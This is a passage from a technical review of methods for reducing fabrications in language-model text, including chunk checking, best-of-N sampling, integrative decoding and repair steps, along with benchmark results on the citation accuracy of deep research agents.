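A fair test would compare checking with other ways of using the same computation. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, which picks one of several complete responses. For long texts, it has the same weakness as checking in very large chunks. Suppose a text has 20 chunks and each has an independent 30% chance of containing a fabrication. Even with a perfect judge, the best of 16 complete drafts would have about 2.6 bad chunks on average. A perfect checker that redraws bad chunks would remove them all after drafting about 29 chunks on average, compared with 320 chunks for the 16 complete drafts.

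This argument supports judging small pieces, not judging them early, because a system could also replace single sentences in a finished draft. It also assumes that the model can produce a correct version. *STARS* accepts or rejects short segments during writing and presents this as more efficient than best-of-N sampling, but the method is meant to match human values, not to improve factual accuracy.

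Integrative decoding uses repeated samples without checking any chunks. The model first writes several responses to the request. For each one, the system builds a prompt containing the request, that response and an instruction to answer again. It then writes one new response from all these prompts together. At each step it picks the token w with the highest total

Σ log p(w | prompt j, new text so far)

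where the sum runs over the prompts j. Suppose three earlier responses lead the model to give "July" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 as a birth month, and "May" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so July wins by 0.084 to 0.014. The new response therefore tends to contain details that most of the earlier ones support.

Cheng and colleagues asked models to list five achievements of each of 250 computer scientists. With integrative decoding, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 42.0% for Llama 3 and from 29.1% to 35.5% for Qwen2. These gains are large enough that integrative decoding should be a standard comparison for methods that check chunks by sampling, such as SHARS. SHARS uses about 10 to 50 times the computation of ordinary generation, according to the Papernotes summary of Li and colleagues' work. Self-Endorse needs two to three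 times as much computation as SHARS for the same precision. Neither SHARS's nor integrative decoding's main results include the other method.

Having a stronger model write the whole answer may also work better than having it repair a weaker model's text. On ASQA, Llama 3.1 8B with repairs by GPT-4o scored 29.4, while GPT-4o alone scored 34.8. When both models had five supporting documents, the scores were 34.0 and 35.0. In that test, GPT-4o generated about 62 tokens per answer when repairing and 60 when writing the whole answer.

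Showing a model more of each source can help it write claims that the sources support. When Chaganti increased the visible part of each retrieved paper from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58%. The share of relevant papers cited stayed near 40%, and the briefs grew by about 235 tokens. The briefs in this test were longer than those in the repair test, so the gains are not directly comparable.

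*RAC* (2024) compared correcting every statement in a draft with correcting only those that failed a check. Correcting everything usually worked better for drafts written without retrieval, because the check had passed statements that needed correction. Drafts written with retrieval had fewer errors, and for these the check helped by preventing unnecessary corrections that introduced new errors.

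### Newer models and long reports

When a model is more accurate, checking has fewer errors to fix and more correct text to damage. Suppose a report makes 500 statements, of which 2% are false, and the checker flags 70% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones. It will flag seven false statements and 49 true ones. If the repair step fixes 58% of the flagged errors, as it did in the tests by Varshney and colleagues, it removes about four. It would add as many errors as it removed if it introduced errors into about 8% of the 49 true statements. If 30% of the report's statements were false instead, the repair step would remove about 61 errors and could introduce errors into at most 35 true statements.

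Repairing its own answers lowered GPT-4o's score on ASQA by more than five points. The effect can also vary between models. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), a verifier rewrote or deleted sentences in material compiled from retrieved documents before another model used that material to answer questions. The fabrication rate fell slightly with Qwen2.5, from 19.1% to 18.3%, but rose with Qwen3.5, from 14.9% to 15.8%. Answer quality, however, got worse with Qwen2.5 and better with Qwen3.5.

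Revision can help a strong model at least as much as a weaker one. In the clinical notes test, it reduced the share of rejected notes by 77% for the small model and by 94% for the frontier model. These figures are based on the checker's verdicts, so they do not establish that the frontier model's notes contained 94% fewer errors.

The citations and facts in long reports by commercial web research agents remain unreliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two benchmarks of 100 research tasks each. In the first, from 2025, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. In the second, DRACO, a 2026 benchmark based on requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.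 DRACO scores reports against grading criteria, so 68% for factual accuracy does not mean that 32% of the statements were false.

These benchmarks measure complete products without comparing results with checking on and off, so they cannot show how much checking contributes. They also measure different things. Because a cited page may fail to support a true claim, or may support a false one, *CompareDR* (2026) has its judge give one verdict on the original citation and another on whether all the available evidence supports the claim. The factuality score in *Thomson* (2026) omits sources that the grader cannot retrieve, even if the reason is an incorrect citation, so an invented reference might not lower the score.

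The experiments on checking during generation used texts much shorter than a report of several thousand words. Singh and Pawar's agents wrote reports of up to 500 words, and the test that repaired sentences in order used answers of about 60 to 160 tokens. Longer reports have problems that rarely arise at these lengths. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), one agent's notes cited a 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, but the agent that assembled the report paraphrased the notes and dropped the citation. A checker that tested only whether statements were true would accept the uncited paraphrase.

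Checking each chunk by itself can also cause false alarms. *Thomson* reports that models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim. If the claim reappears ten pages later, a checker that cannot see the earlier citation may flag it as unsupported. Checking individual claims also cannot detect an important topic that the report never mentions. *DRBench Pro* (2026) treats such omissions separately from unsupported claims, and finding them requires reviewing the whole report.
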